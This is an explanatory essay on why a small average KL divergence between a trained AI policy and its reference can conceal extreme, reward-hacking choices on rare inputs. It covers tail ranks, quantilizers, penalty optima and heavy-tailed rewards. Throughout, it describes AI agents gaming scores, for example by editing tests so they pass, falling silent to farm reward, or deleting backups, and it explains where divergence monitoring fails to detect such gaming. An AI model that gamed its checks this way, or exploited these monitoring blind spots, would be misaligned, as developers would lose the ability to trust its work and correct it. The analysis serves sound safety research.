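# How a small average divergence can hide extreme choices on rare inputs

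## Policies, references and what an average divergence measures

When developers train an AI system further, they usually want to know how much its behaviour has changed, and the figure they quote is often an average over many inputs. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests. On 9,999 of them, it behaves exactly as the earlier version would. On the remaining one, it takes an action that the earlier version would take once in a million tries, and that action scores better than almost anything else available. The average difference between the two versions is still only about 0.0014 on the usual scale, where zero means identical behaviour.

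### Policies, contexts and scores

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. A language model is a policy whose context is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). We can also treat the user's prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. For an agent using software tools, the context is the situation at one step of a task and the action might be a command. The reference policy is the baseline to which another policy is compared, usually the same model before the training under study.

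A scoring function ranks the actions in a context from worse to better. It might be a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how much people will like a response, or the share of tests that a piece of code passes. The function is a proxy for what the developers want, so it can rank actions differently than they would.

With a reference and a score in hand, one can say how extreme a choice is. The tail rank of an action is the share of the reference's own actions in that context that score at least as high. For a context x, an action a and a scoring function S:

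tail rank = probability that S(x, b) ≥ S(x, a), with b drawn from the reference

If 30 per cent of the reference's solutions to a coding problem score at least as well as the policy's, the tail rank is 0.3. A value near zero means the reference would hardly ever score that well.

The idea is old. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) counted the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divided by the number of all possible outcomes. He then took the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal to get a figure in bits, so one in a million is about 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaced the plain count with a default probability distribution, which turns the fraction into the default chance of doing at least this well. Some readers of that post objected that the result then depends entirely on the choice of default, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley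 and hard in a desert. The objection is weaker for trained AI systems, because the reference is an actual model that anyone with access can sample from. The tail rank is still relative to that reference, so cheating gets an unremarkable rank if the reference already cheats on its tests half the time.

An action can also be rare without being extreme. A reference might word a refusal in one particular way once in a million tries, and that refusal might score the same as all its other refusals, so its tail rank would be far from zero. Extreme actions are always rare, however. An action with a tail rank of one in a million has a probability of at most one in a million under the reference, because the tail rank includes the action's own probability.

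### KL divergence in one context

Tail rank needs a score. The standard measure of how much two policies differ does without one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's for each action, weights it by the policy's probability, and adds up the results. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference:

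D(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) ln [ π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a coding assistant that faces a failing test. It can repair the program, or it can edit the test so that the test passes. The reference repairs the program with probability 0.9 and edits the test with probability 0.1. After training, the policy does each half the time. The divergence in this context is

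0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

The first term is negative because the policy repairs the program less often than the reference does, but the total can never be negative. If the policy had edited the test every time, the sum would have had only one term, ln(1 / 0.1), which is 2.303 nats. In general, if a policy is certain to take an action, its divergence from the reference is the logarithm of one over the reference's probability for that action. If the reference's probability is one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Spread over 10,000 requests, that averages 0.0014 nats per request, as in the opening example. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that the reference would never take.

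The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If the reference comes first, its probabilities weight the average, and the same example gives 0.368 nats. Training penalties normally put the policy first. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a safety reason to prefer that order: the divergence can be high when a policy starts doing something the reference almost never does, even when measures based on the plain difference between probabilities stay small.

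### From one context to many

Now draw the contexts from some fixed distribution d, such as the requests that users send in a typical week. The policy produces a given pair of context and action with probability d(x)π(a | x), and the reference produces it with probability d(x)π₀(a | x). In the ratio of the two, d(x) cancels. What remains is the log ratio for the action alone, and its expected value is

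D(whole) = Σₓ d(x) D(x)

By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence between the two policies' behaviour as a whole is the mean of the per-context divergences.

The average KL divergence is an exact quantity, which Cohen and colleagues explain in terms of an observer who does not know which of the two policies is acting. When the trained policy is acting, the KL divergence is the expected evidence of this from its actions. A small average means that an exchange picked at random from d is expected to provide little such evidence. This applies to random picks from d, and a different d can give a very different average for the same two policies.

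In a response or task with several steps, each action affects later contexts, so d is no longer fixed. By the chain rule, the divergence over a whole response equals the expected sum of the next-token divergences along responses sampled from the policy. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this identity to build an estimate with lower variance. The identity also holds for an agent's sequence of actions.

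### Three averages, three blind spots

For models that answer prompts, divergence is usually reported as an average over a corpus of prompts. A prompt that makes up one ten-thousandth of the corpus gets one ten-thousandth of the weight, and a prompt outside the corpus gets none. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, took a similar approach with 10,000 fixed texts and 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. They estimated a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. Their texts averaged about 972 bytes, so the same gap is roughly 390 bits per text, and the choice of denominator can make a change look slight or enormous. They checked that other random draws from the same collection gave nearly the same values, but this is no evidence about texts from other domains, which they did not examine.

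Within a response, divergence is averaged over tokens. A 500-token reply can match the reference on 499 tokens and differ on the one that turns a "no" into a "yes", or that names the tool to run next. The longer the reply, the less that one token raises the per-token average, because it is averaged with more predictable tokens.

The logged number is usually an estimate as well. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on training language models, gives the common method, which is to sample a response, add up the log probabilities of its tokens under each model, and subtract one total from the other. Amini and colleagues point out that such estimates are correct on average but so noisy that some are negative, which a true divergence cannot be. An exact average gives a rare departure a small weight, but an estimate misses it entirely if the sample contains no instance of it.

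For tasks with many steps, the average covers the situations along the way. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that limits how far each training update may move a policy from the previous one. The proof that updates improve the policy needs a bound on the largest divergence in any state. Enforcing a limit at every state was impractical, so the method instead limits the average over the states that the old policy visits, which the paper calls a "heuristic approximation". In the experiments, this scored about as well on the tasks as the stricter rule, but the scores don't show how far the policy moved in the state where it changed most.

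The average also depends on which policy's states it covers. Schulman and colleagues average over states that the old policy reaches, while Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define the divergence over states that the trained policy reaches. Only the second average includes situations that the trained policy reaches but the old one never did. Even then, a single irreversible step, such as deleting a backup, gets only 1/200 of the weight in a 200-step task.

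### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

A maximizer is a policy that picks the highest-scoring action it can find. A satisficer accepts any action that scores above some level. A quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference's actions, ranked by score.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI, proposed the quantilizer because maximizing a score is dangerous when the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Satisficing, or accepting any action that scores above a threshold, is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because the highest-scoring action is also acceptable. MIRI notes that a satisficer might even build a maximizer because doing so is an effective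 way to reach its threshold.

A quantilizer provides protection by capping each action's probability relative to the reference. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer with q = 1 copies the reference, and one with q close to zero approaches the maximizer. For any q in between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference. So if the reference causes some hidden expected harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most ten times as much.

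Average divergence can rank these policies in the wrong order for anyone worried about the single worst choice. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of ln(10), or about 2.3 nats, from the reference in every context, more than 1,600 times the average divergence of the assistant in the opening example. Yet the quantilizer never makes any action more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference, while the assistant made one action a million times as likely. The assistant maximizes in a small set of contexts and behaves like the reference elsewhere, which is called localized maximization.

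### Why closeness to a reference counts as evidence

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carey recounts a case from the video game Coastrunners, in which a learning system maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Optimizing an imperfect score mildly often improves what the developers care about, but optimizing it to an extreme can ruin it, so they want some sign that the optimization has stayed mild.

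Developers most often judge a policy by how close it stays to a reference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the policy to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the policy's average divergence from the reference. Kwa and colleagues explain that developers hope this will keep the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its errors are small. Gao and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this. They used KL divergence to measure how much optimization had taken place, and found that true performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large. But both divergence and performance were measured as averages, so the result gives little guidance about a policy that departs from its reference on one request in ten thousand.

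Lambert reports that recent training recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty. Developers still log the divergence in runs with no penalty, and Lambert cites research in which reinforcement learning tended to settle on solutions close to the original model anyway. That finding is also based on a mean over the inputs of the new task.

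The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* argues that a small divergence is reassuring. Its example is a model that has learned to carry a grandmother out of a burning building by the front door. Training that shifts the model's action probabilities only a little should not lead it to blow up the building, even though that would get her out quickly, unless similar strategies have worked for it before. One reply argues that the divergence operates mostly at the level of sentences, keeping the English natural, and that the model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking (scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

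If a policy always ends its response with a plan that its reference would reach once in a million tries, its divergence from the reference over the whole response is at least 13.8 nats, however smoothly the response reads. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average over a thousand-token response can be as low as 0.014 nats per token.

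## The arithmetic: how much a small average allows

The logarithm that gave 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million action also gives the divergence from choosing among a group of top-scoring actions. Multiplying that divergence by the share of contexts where the choice occurs gives its contribution to the average.

### The cost of an extreme choice

For a given context, let T be the set of top-scoring actions that together have probability q under the reference. If q = 0.01, T contains the actions the reference takes in its best 1% of tries. A policy that always acts within T gives the set a total probability of 1 instead of q, so it is 1/q times as likely as the reference to choose an action in T.

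The smallest divergence comes from keeping the reference's own proportions within T and multiplying every probability by 1/q, which is what a quantilizer does. Every log ratio then equals ln(1/q), and so does the divergence. A policy that favours some actions in T over others has a larger divergence:

D(x) = ln(1/q) + D(policy ‖ reference restricted to T)

The last term is itself a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so ln(1/q) is the minimum for any policy that always acts within T. If the policy does this in a share e of contexts, and its divergence averages b in the others, then

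average divergence = e ln(1/q) + (1 − e) b

When e is small, the extreme contexts add about e × ln(1/q) to the average.

Suppose training has caused ordinary changes, such as a friendlier tone, that average 0.05 nats per context. Suppose also that in 1 context out of 10,000, the policy picks from the reference's top one-in-a-million choices. Those contexts add the same 0.0014 nats as in the opening example, so the average rises from 0.0500 to 0.0514. A slightly friendlier tone could raise the average by the same amount.

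The table gives the added divergence, in nats, for other values of e and q.

| Share of contexts (e) | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 10,000 | q = 1 in a million | q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.207 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0092 | 0.0138 | 0.0207 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00046 | 0.00092 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |

The average divergence is proportional to e but grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Actions in the right column are ten million times rarer under the reference than those in the left, but the average divergence is only 4.5 times as large. Average divergence is therefore a fair guide to how often a policy is extreme, but a poor measure of how extreme it is.

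Best-of-n sampling shows roughly how much selection 13.8 nats allows. The method draws n responses from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats on its divergence from the reference. For the best of a million responses, the bound is 12.8 nats. This is one nat below ln(1,000,000) because the best of a million draws falls outside the reference's top one in a million about 37 per cent of the time. A divergence of 13.8 nats is enough for the best of about 2.7 million.

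### How many contexts can be extreme

The calculation also works in reverse. Given only the average, how many contexts could have a very large divergence? Since no context has a negative divergence, none can offset another. If a share s of contexts has a divergence of at least K, those contexts alone contribute at least s × K to the average. This gives Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability:

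share of contexts with divergence of at least K ≤ average divergence / K

For an average of 0.05 nats and K = 13.8, the limit is 0.0036, or 1 context in 276. A service that handles a million requests a day could have about 3,600 such requests and still average 0.05 nats.

The policy can reach that limit only if it matches the reference exactly in all other contexts, which is rare after training. If the other contexts average 0.04 nats, only 0.01 is left for the extreme ones, and the limit falls to roughly 1 in 1,400. But a developer who knows only the overall average doesn't know how much of it comes from each group.

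The average has to be far smaller to rule out such contexts. For a test set of 10,000 equally weighted prompts, an average below 0.00138 nats guarantees that no prompt has a divergence of 13.8 nats or more. For a million prompts, the average would have to be below 0.0000138 nats. Routine training changes would usually produce a larger average than either of these.

A context can also be dangerous well below 13.8 nats, because a policy need not take the extreme action every time. Let p be the probability that the policy acts within the reference's top fraction q. The smallest possible divergence in that context is

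p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)]

With q at one in a million and p at one half, this comes to 6.2 nats. If the average is 0.05 nats, the policy can therefore take a one-in-a-million action at least half the time in up to 1 context in 124.

### Always in a few contexts, or occasionally in all of them

Suppose the reference policy takes an action with a probability of one in a million, and two other policies each take it on 1 per cent of requests. The localized policy always takes it in a particular 1 per cent of contexts and copies the reference in the rest. The other policy takes it with a probability of 1 per cent in every context.

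For the localized policy, the average divergence is 0.01 × 13.816 = 0.138 nats. For the policy that spreads its extreme actions evenly, every context has the same divergence:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.082 nats

Kwa and colleagues use a shorter approximation for such mixtures, p ln(p/q), which gives 0.092 nats here. It leaves out the small negative term that arises because the policy takes all its other actions slightly less often.

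Localized maximization thus has a larger average divergence than an even spread, provided that the divergence is measured within each context before averaging. An even spread needs the least average divergence to reach any given overall frequency of extreme actions, so it sets the upper limit on that frequency for a given average divergence. With an average of 0.05 nats, a policy can take one-in-a-million actions on at most 1 request in 155, compared with 1 in 276 if it either always or never takes them in a given context.

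The difference between 0.138 and 0.082 is 0.056 nats, which is the binary entropy of 1 per cent. Binary entropy measures the uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome:

h(0.01) = −0.01 ln(0.01) − 0.99 ln(0.99) = 0.0461 + 0.0099 = 0.056 nats

Here the outcome is whether the next action will be extreme. The context completely determines this outcome under the localized policy but doesn't help predict it under the evenly spread one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the general result that when one variable completely determines another, the information it carries about the other equals the other's entropy.

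The gap matters when someone pools outputs before comparing them. A developer might count how often an assistant takes a certain kind of action in a week, before and after training, without recording which request led to which action. In the pooled counts, both policies take extreme actions 1 per cent of the time and diverge from the reference by 0.082 nats. Pooling removes two-fifths of the localized policy's divergence and makes the two policies indistinguishable.

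The loss is proportionally greater when the extreme contexts are rarer. If the localized policy is extreme in 1 context in 10,000, its average divergence is 0.0014 nats, but the pooled figure is only 0.00036. If it is extreme in one context in a million, the pooled figure is zero, because the policy takes one-in-a-million actions exactly as often overall as the reference does, but only in those contexts.

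Pooling can hide large changes too. Suppose 1 per cent of requests ask an assistant to delete a folder and another 1 per cent ask it to copy one. The reference does as asked, except that one time in a million it does the other task instead. A policy that always swaps the two tasks has a divergence of 13.8 nats on each of these requests, which adds 0.276 nats to the average over all requests. Yet the weekly totals of deletions and copies don't change. For a fixed mix of contexts, pooling can lower the measured divergence but never raise it.

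### Would another measure of divergence be stricter?

The logarithm in KL divergence lets a policy make a very rare action much more likely with only a small increase in divergence. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares KL with the chi-squared divergence, which squares the relative change in each action's probability and averages the squares over actions drawn from the reference. Russo considers the highest probability a policy can give, in one context and under a fixed divergence limit, to an action whose probability under the reference is δ. As δ shrinks, this maximum falls in proportion to 1/ln(1/δ) under a KL limit and much faster, in proportion to √δ, under a chi-squared limit.

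Cohen and colleagues contrast this divergence with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They prove that if developers limit only total variation distance, the policy with the best expected score raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions, by an amount that does not depend on how rare those actions were.

The following table shows the highest probability a policy can give a rare action in one context when each measure is limited to 0.05.

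| Measure limited to 0.05 | Reference probability 1 in a million | Reference probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 5% | 5% |
| KL divergence | 0.64% | 0.36% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.022% | 0.0007% |

The three measures have different scales, so a limit of 0.05 is not equally strict for each, and comparing values across a row is more useful. When the action becomes a thousand times rarer, the ceiling does not change under total variation, falls by less than half under KL divergence, and falls about 32-fold under chi-squared divergence.

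An average of chi-squared divergences would also rise sharply under localized maximization. In a context where a policy always picks from the reference's top one in a million, the chi-squared divergence is at least 999,999. One such context in 10,000 brings the average to about 100, while the average KL divergence is 0.0014. But an estimate from sampled contexts shows this only if the sample includes such a context, and a random sample of a few hundred would usually miss it.

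### What a small average rules out

A small average does rule out frequent extreme behaviour. A policy that takes one-in-a-million actions on a tenth of all requests has an average divergence of at least about 1.06 nats, far above 0.05, even if it spreads those actions in the way that minimizes the average.

A small average divergence also limits how often a policy can produce a long string that is very unlikely under the reference. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the ordinary output of the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. Its log probability under the chat model was −1,339.70, so a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of about 1,340 nats.

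Now suppose that a policy copies the chat model 99 per cent of the time and produces this string the other 1 per cent. Its divergence is about

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 0.01 × 1,335.09 = 13.35 nats

The divergence here is 13.35 nats, which is 267 times the 0.05 nats of the earlier examples, so an average that small rules out producing the string at this frequency. The string also raises the mean score by only about 0.02, a small gain for that much divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could draw every response from the chat model's top 1 in 630,000.

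Even this string could go unnoticed if it were used much less often. It would add 0.13 nats to the average if used on 1 request in 10,000, which would still stand out against a background of 0.05. On one request in a million, it would add 0.0013 nats, about as much as taking the one-in-a-million action in 1 context out of 10,000.

Always producing the string requires a large divergence because it is one exact sequence, and the same is true of ordinary exact sequences. For example, a polite reply might have 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference, given the tokens before it. The whole reply then has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, so a policy that always gives it word for word has a divergence of 69 nats, even though the reply's score might be average. That is five times the divergence of a policy that always chooses from the top one in a million replies, which can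 vary its wording as the reference would.

Always taking a broad type of action requires much less divergence than always giving one exact response, because the reference's probability for a type is the sum of its probabilities for every action of that type. An agent can delete a backup with many different commands and explain itself in countless ways. If all of these together make up one in a million of the reference's responses, a policy can delete the backup every time with a divergence of 13.8 nats, however improbable each exact response is. Most behaviour that worries developers is of this kind, because the harm seldom depends on the exact words.

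Cohen and colleagues showed how little divergence a broad change can require. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student, and rewarded it when a separate model judged the student's replies positive in tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The reference model was the Mixtral base model, which also wrote the student's replies. They capped the total divergence for each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

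With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, more empty turns were likely under the reference as well, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher made the same switch only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the reference's teacher over the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent.

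Averaged over the 256 tokens, these caps are 0.04 and 0.08 nats per token. Longer conversations with the same total caps had lower per-token averages, but empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat cap and more frequent under the 20-nat cap. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total divergence of a conversation. But averaging that total over many conversations can still hide a large divergence in a few of them. If a policy made the 20-nat switch in 1 conversation out of 10,000, the switch would add 0.002 nats to the average per conversation.

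A finite divergence rules out any action that the reference would never take. For a language model this excludes very little, because the model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every string. The people whose writing it learned from may avoid some actions more reliably. Cohen and colleagues note that a total of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even that small a share of real teaching conversations. The trained policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the model trained to imitate people.

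A policy can be close to a model trained to imitate people and still be far from the people themselves, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the model takes it 1 per cent of the time. The divergence of the people from the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

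## Why training can concentrate its changes on a few inputs

A small average divergence allows extreme choices in a few contexts, but is not by itself a reason to expect them, because training could produce the same average by changing choices slightly in every context. The usual training objective favours concentrating the changes whenever a few contexts offer much more reward than the rest.

### The best policy under a penalty

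Suppose developers train a policy to maximize its expected reward minus β times its average KL divergence from the reference. The reward is the scoring function here, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Within one context, the quantity to maximize is

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln [π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the probabilities π(a) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for such a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

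r(a) − β (ln [π(a) / π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(a) gives the optimum:

π*(a | x) = π₀(a | x) exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by exp(reward / β), then divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts.

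In the coding assistant example, the reference repairs the program with probability 0.9 and edits the test with probability 0.1. If editing the test earns 1.1 more reward and β is 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of editing by exp(2.2), or about 9, which makes the two actions about equally likely. If β is 0.1, the policy edits the test more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Why rarity offers no protection

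Over many contexts, the objective is an average weighted by each context's frequency d(x):

Σₓ d(x) [expected reward in x − β D(x)]

A context's frequency, d(x), multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so making the context a thousand times rarer doesn't change the best trade-off between them. That is why d(x) does not appear in the formula for π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes this reasoning in a proof. The objective is an expectation over separate problems, one for each context, so a policy that solves each of them also maximizes the whole objective. The optimal policy exploits the reward as fully on a prompt that one user in a million sends as on the most common prompt. If a context never occurs in training, the objective doesn't constrain the policy there.

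How much training changes the choices in a context depends on how much the reward varies within that context. Suppose the reference's rewards in each context follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting that distribution by exp(reward / β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves it normal with the same standard deviation. The mean therefore shifts by σ/β standard deviations, and the divergence is half the square of that shift, or σ²/(2β²).

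Suppose β = 2 and rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in nearly all contexts. In one context in 1,000, the standard deviation is 12, perhaps because that context is a project where an agent earns points for each passing test and can write its own tests.

| At the optimum | Common contexts | One context in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rewards | 1 | 12 |
| Shift, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 6 |
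| Rise in mean reward | 0.5 | 72 |
| Divergence | 0.125 nats | 18 nats |
| Tail rank of a typical choice | 0.31 | 1 in a billion |

The average divergence is 0.999 × 0.125 + 0.001 × 18 = 0.143 nats, only slightly more than the 0.125 it would be without the unusual contexts. If those contexts came up once in a million requests, the policy would still shift by six standard deviations in them, but the average would be 0.12502. Real rewards are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that far out, so the one-in-a-billion figure is only illustrative.

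Some training methods even out the differences in spread that drive this example. The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. In the version that *Knapsack RL* (2025) describes, it then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. That would give every context in the example a spread of 1 and a shift of only half a standard deviation. But with pass/fail rewards, the same division amplifies rare successes. If only 1 response in a group of 16 passes, it gets a weight of 3.9. If half of them pass, each passing response gets a weight of 1.

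Pass/fail rewards also concentrate the largest changes on tasks that the reference nearly always fails. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β shrinks towards zero, the tilted optimum approaches the reference restricted to the responses that pass. A quantilizer does the same when its fraction q equals the reference's pass rate. The divergence in each context therefore approaches the logarithm of one over that rate. It is zero for a task that the reference always passes, 0.69 nats for one that it passes half the time, and 13.8 nats for one that it passes once in a million tries. If the only responses that pass a task are cheats, and the reference rarely produces them, the optimal policy still cheats almost every time when β is small.

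### A cap on the average works as one shared budget

Developers can cap divergence instead of penalizing it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two approaches are equivalent within one context, and the main step of their proof also works for an average over contexts. If another policy earned more reward with the same average divergence, it would also do better under the penalty, so the policy that is optimal under the penalty must also be optimal under a cap equal to its average divergence. In the example above, capping the average at 0.143 nats therefore gives the same policy as β = 2, with a divergence of 18 nats in one context in 1,000.

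A cap on the average divergence applies to all contexts together, so the optimal policy distributes divergence among them to gain the most reward overall. In the example, this means that a little more divergence would add reward at the same rate in every context, 2 per nat. A rare context with widely varying rewards takes far more divergence before the rate falls to 2.

Capping the divergence at 0.143 nats in each context would limit the shift to 0.53 standard deviations everywhere. The mean reward would then rise by 0.540 instead of 0.572, so the developers would give up only about 5 per cent of the gain to prevent the extreme choices.

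Under a shared budget, a change in ordinary contexts can also make the policy's choices in rare ones more extreme. Suppose the developers revise their reward model so that rewards in common contexts vary half as much, and they keep the logged average divergence at 0.143 nats. The optimal policy then uses less of the budget in common contexts and more in rare ones, where the divergence rises from 18 to 52 nats and the shift from 6 standard deviations to more than 10.

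The first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models used a controller that could concentrate changes on a few inputs. As Lambert explains, the developers chose a target for the average divergence. After each update, the controller raised β, the penalty's weight, by up to 2 per cent if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2 per cent if it was below. If a fall in divergence on ordinary prompts brought the average below the target, the controller would weaken the penalty on every prompt.

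*Anchored Decoding* (2026) is a method for reducing the risk that a model reproduces copyrighted text by limiting a response's total divergence from a safer model. An equal cap on every token would leave part of the limit unused where the two models already agree, so the method deliberately carries the unused part forward. The guarantee applies to the whole response, so a single token late in a passage where the models mostly agree can diverge much more than an equal share would allow.

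Caps and penalties can behave differently in practice, even though their optima match. Cohen and colleagues first tried a constant penalty per token for the teacher in their conversation experiment. Once the teacher found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to stop it prevented the teacher from learning at all. They switched to a fixed budget for each conversation. A budget of 20 nats was enough for the teacher both to fall silent and to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into each conversation.

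### Rewards with heavy tails

In the example with normally distributed rewards, the policy has to diverge a lot from the reference in the unusual contexts to reach very high rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can reach them with almost no divergence if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given reward falls more slowly than any exponential as that reward increases. In that case, for any target reward and any positive limit on divergence, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

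The proof uses a distribution in which rewards above a threshold t occur with probability about 1/t. As t increases, these rewards become rarer, but each is large enough to keep the mean up. The table compares a heavy-tailed reference, where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where the probability is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
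|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.000027 nats | 1.00 nats |

The mean reward rises by 1.3 to 1.5 in each heavy-tailed case and by about 1 in each light-tailed case. With the heavy tail and a threshold of a million, a policy whose reward exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 tries raises its mean reward by about 150, with a divergence of 0.003 nats.

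The theorem doesn't require the extreme actions to fall in particular contexts, but confining them to a few adds little to the average divergence. Suppose the policy exceeds the threshold of one million in only one context in 1,000, where it does so once in 1,000 tries, and matches the reference in all other contexts. The gain in mean reward is the same as in the table's last row, and the average divergence is 0.000034 nats instead of 0.000027.

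Kwa and colleagues also describe a toy model in which a policy can adjust the true quality of its responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how severely. Under a cap on divergence, the policy can raise its reward by making each hack more severe while either hacking less often or letting quality fall. Once the expected reward is large, it gains more by letting quality fall than by hacking less often. They think such a policy would probably end up no more useful than the reference policy, but they do not prove this for the toy model.

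There are good reasons to doubt that this happens today. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one of them. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also point out that low-divergence policies are only one kind of high-scoring policy. With a fixed penalty, they expect it is more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which a developer would see in the average divergence.

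Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise note that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. To test heavy tails, they had to create them, by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on these rewards, with a KL penalty. The training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The stronger model's score held up much better when they replaced KL with Rényi divergences of order 2 and above, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily. (The order-2 version is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.)

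In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model with strings of tokens that did not have to make sense. Here the heavier tails came from the attack itself, and the KL penalty again restrained them less than the Rényi penalties did. But the reward model received the response without the prompt, which made it easier to exploit than in normal use. The curves also average over prompts, so they do not show whether the damage was concentrated in a few of them.

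Bounded rewards rule out the theorem's unlimited gains. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the optimal policy can make an action at most exp(1 / β) times as likely as it was under the reference. With β = 2, that is a factor of 1.65. With β = 0.05, it is about 485 million, which is enough to nearly maximize reward on particular inputs. If an action that the reference takes once in a million tries earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the optimal policy takes it 99.8 per cent of the time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate a drawback of bounds with a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses once its rewards are clipped.

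### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem in which the departure from the reference depends on the context. Their reference is an idealized imitator, which predicts what trusted people would do by weighing every computable hypothesis about them, with more weight on shorter programs. The theorem concerns unprecedented events, which have never happened in the imitator's history. One of their example events is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

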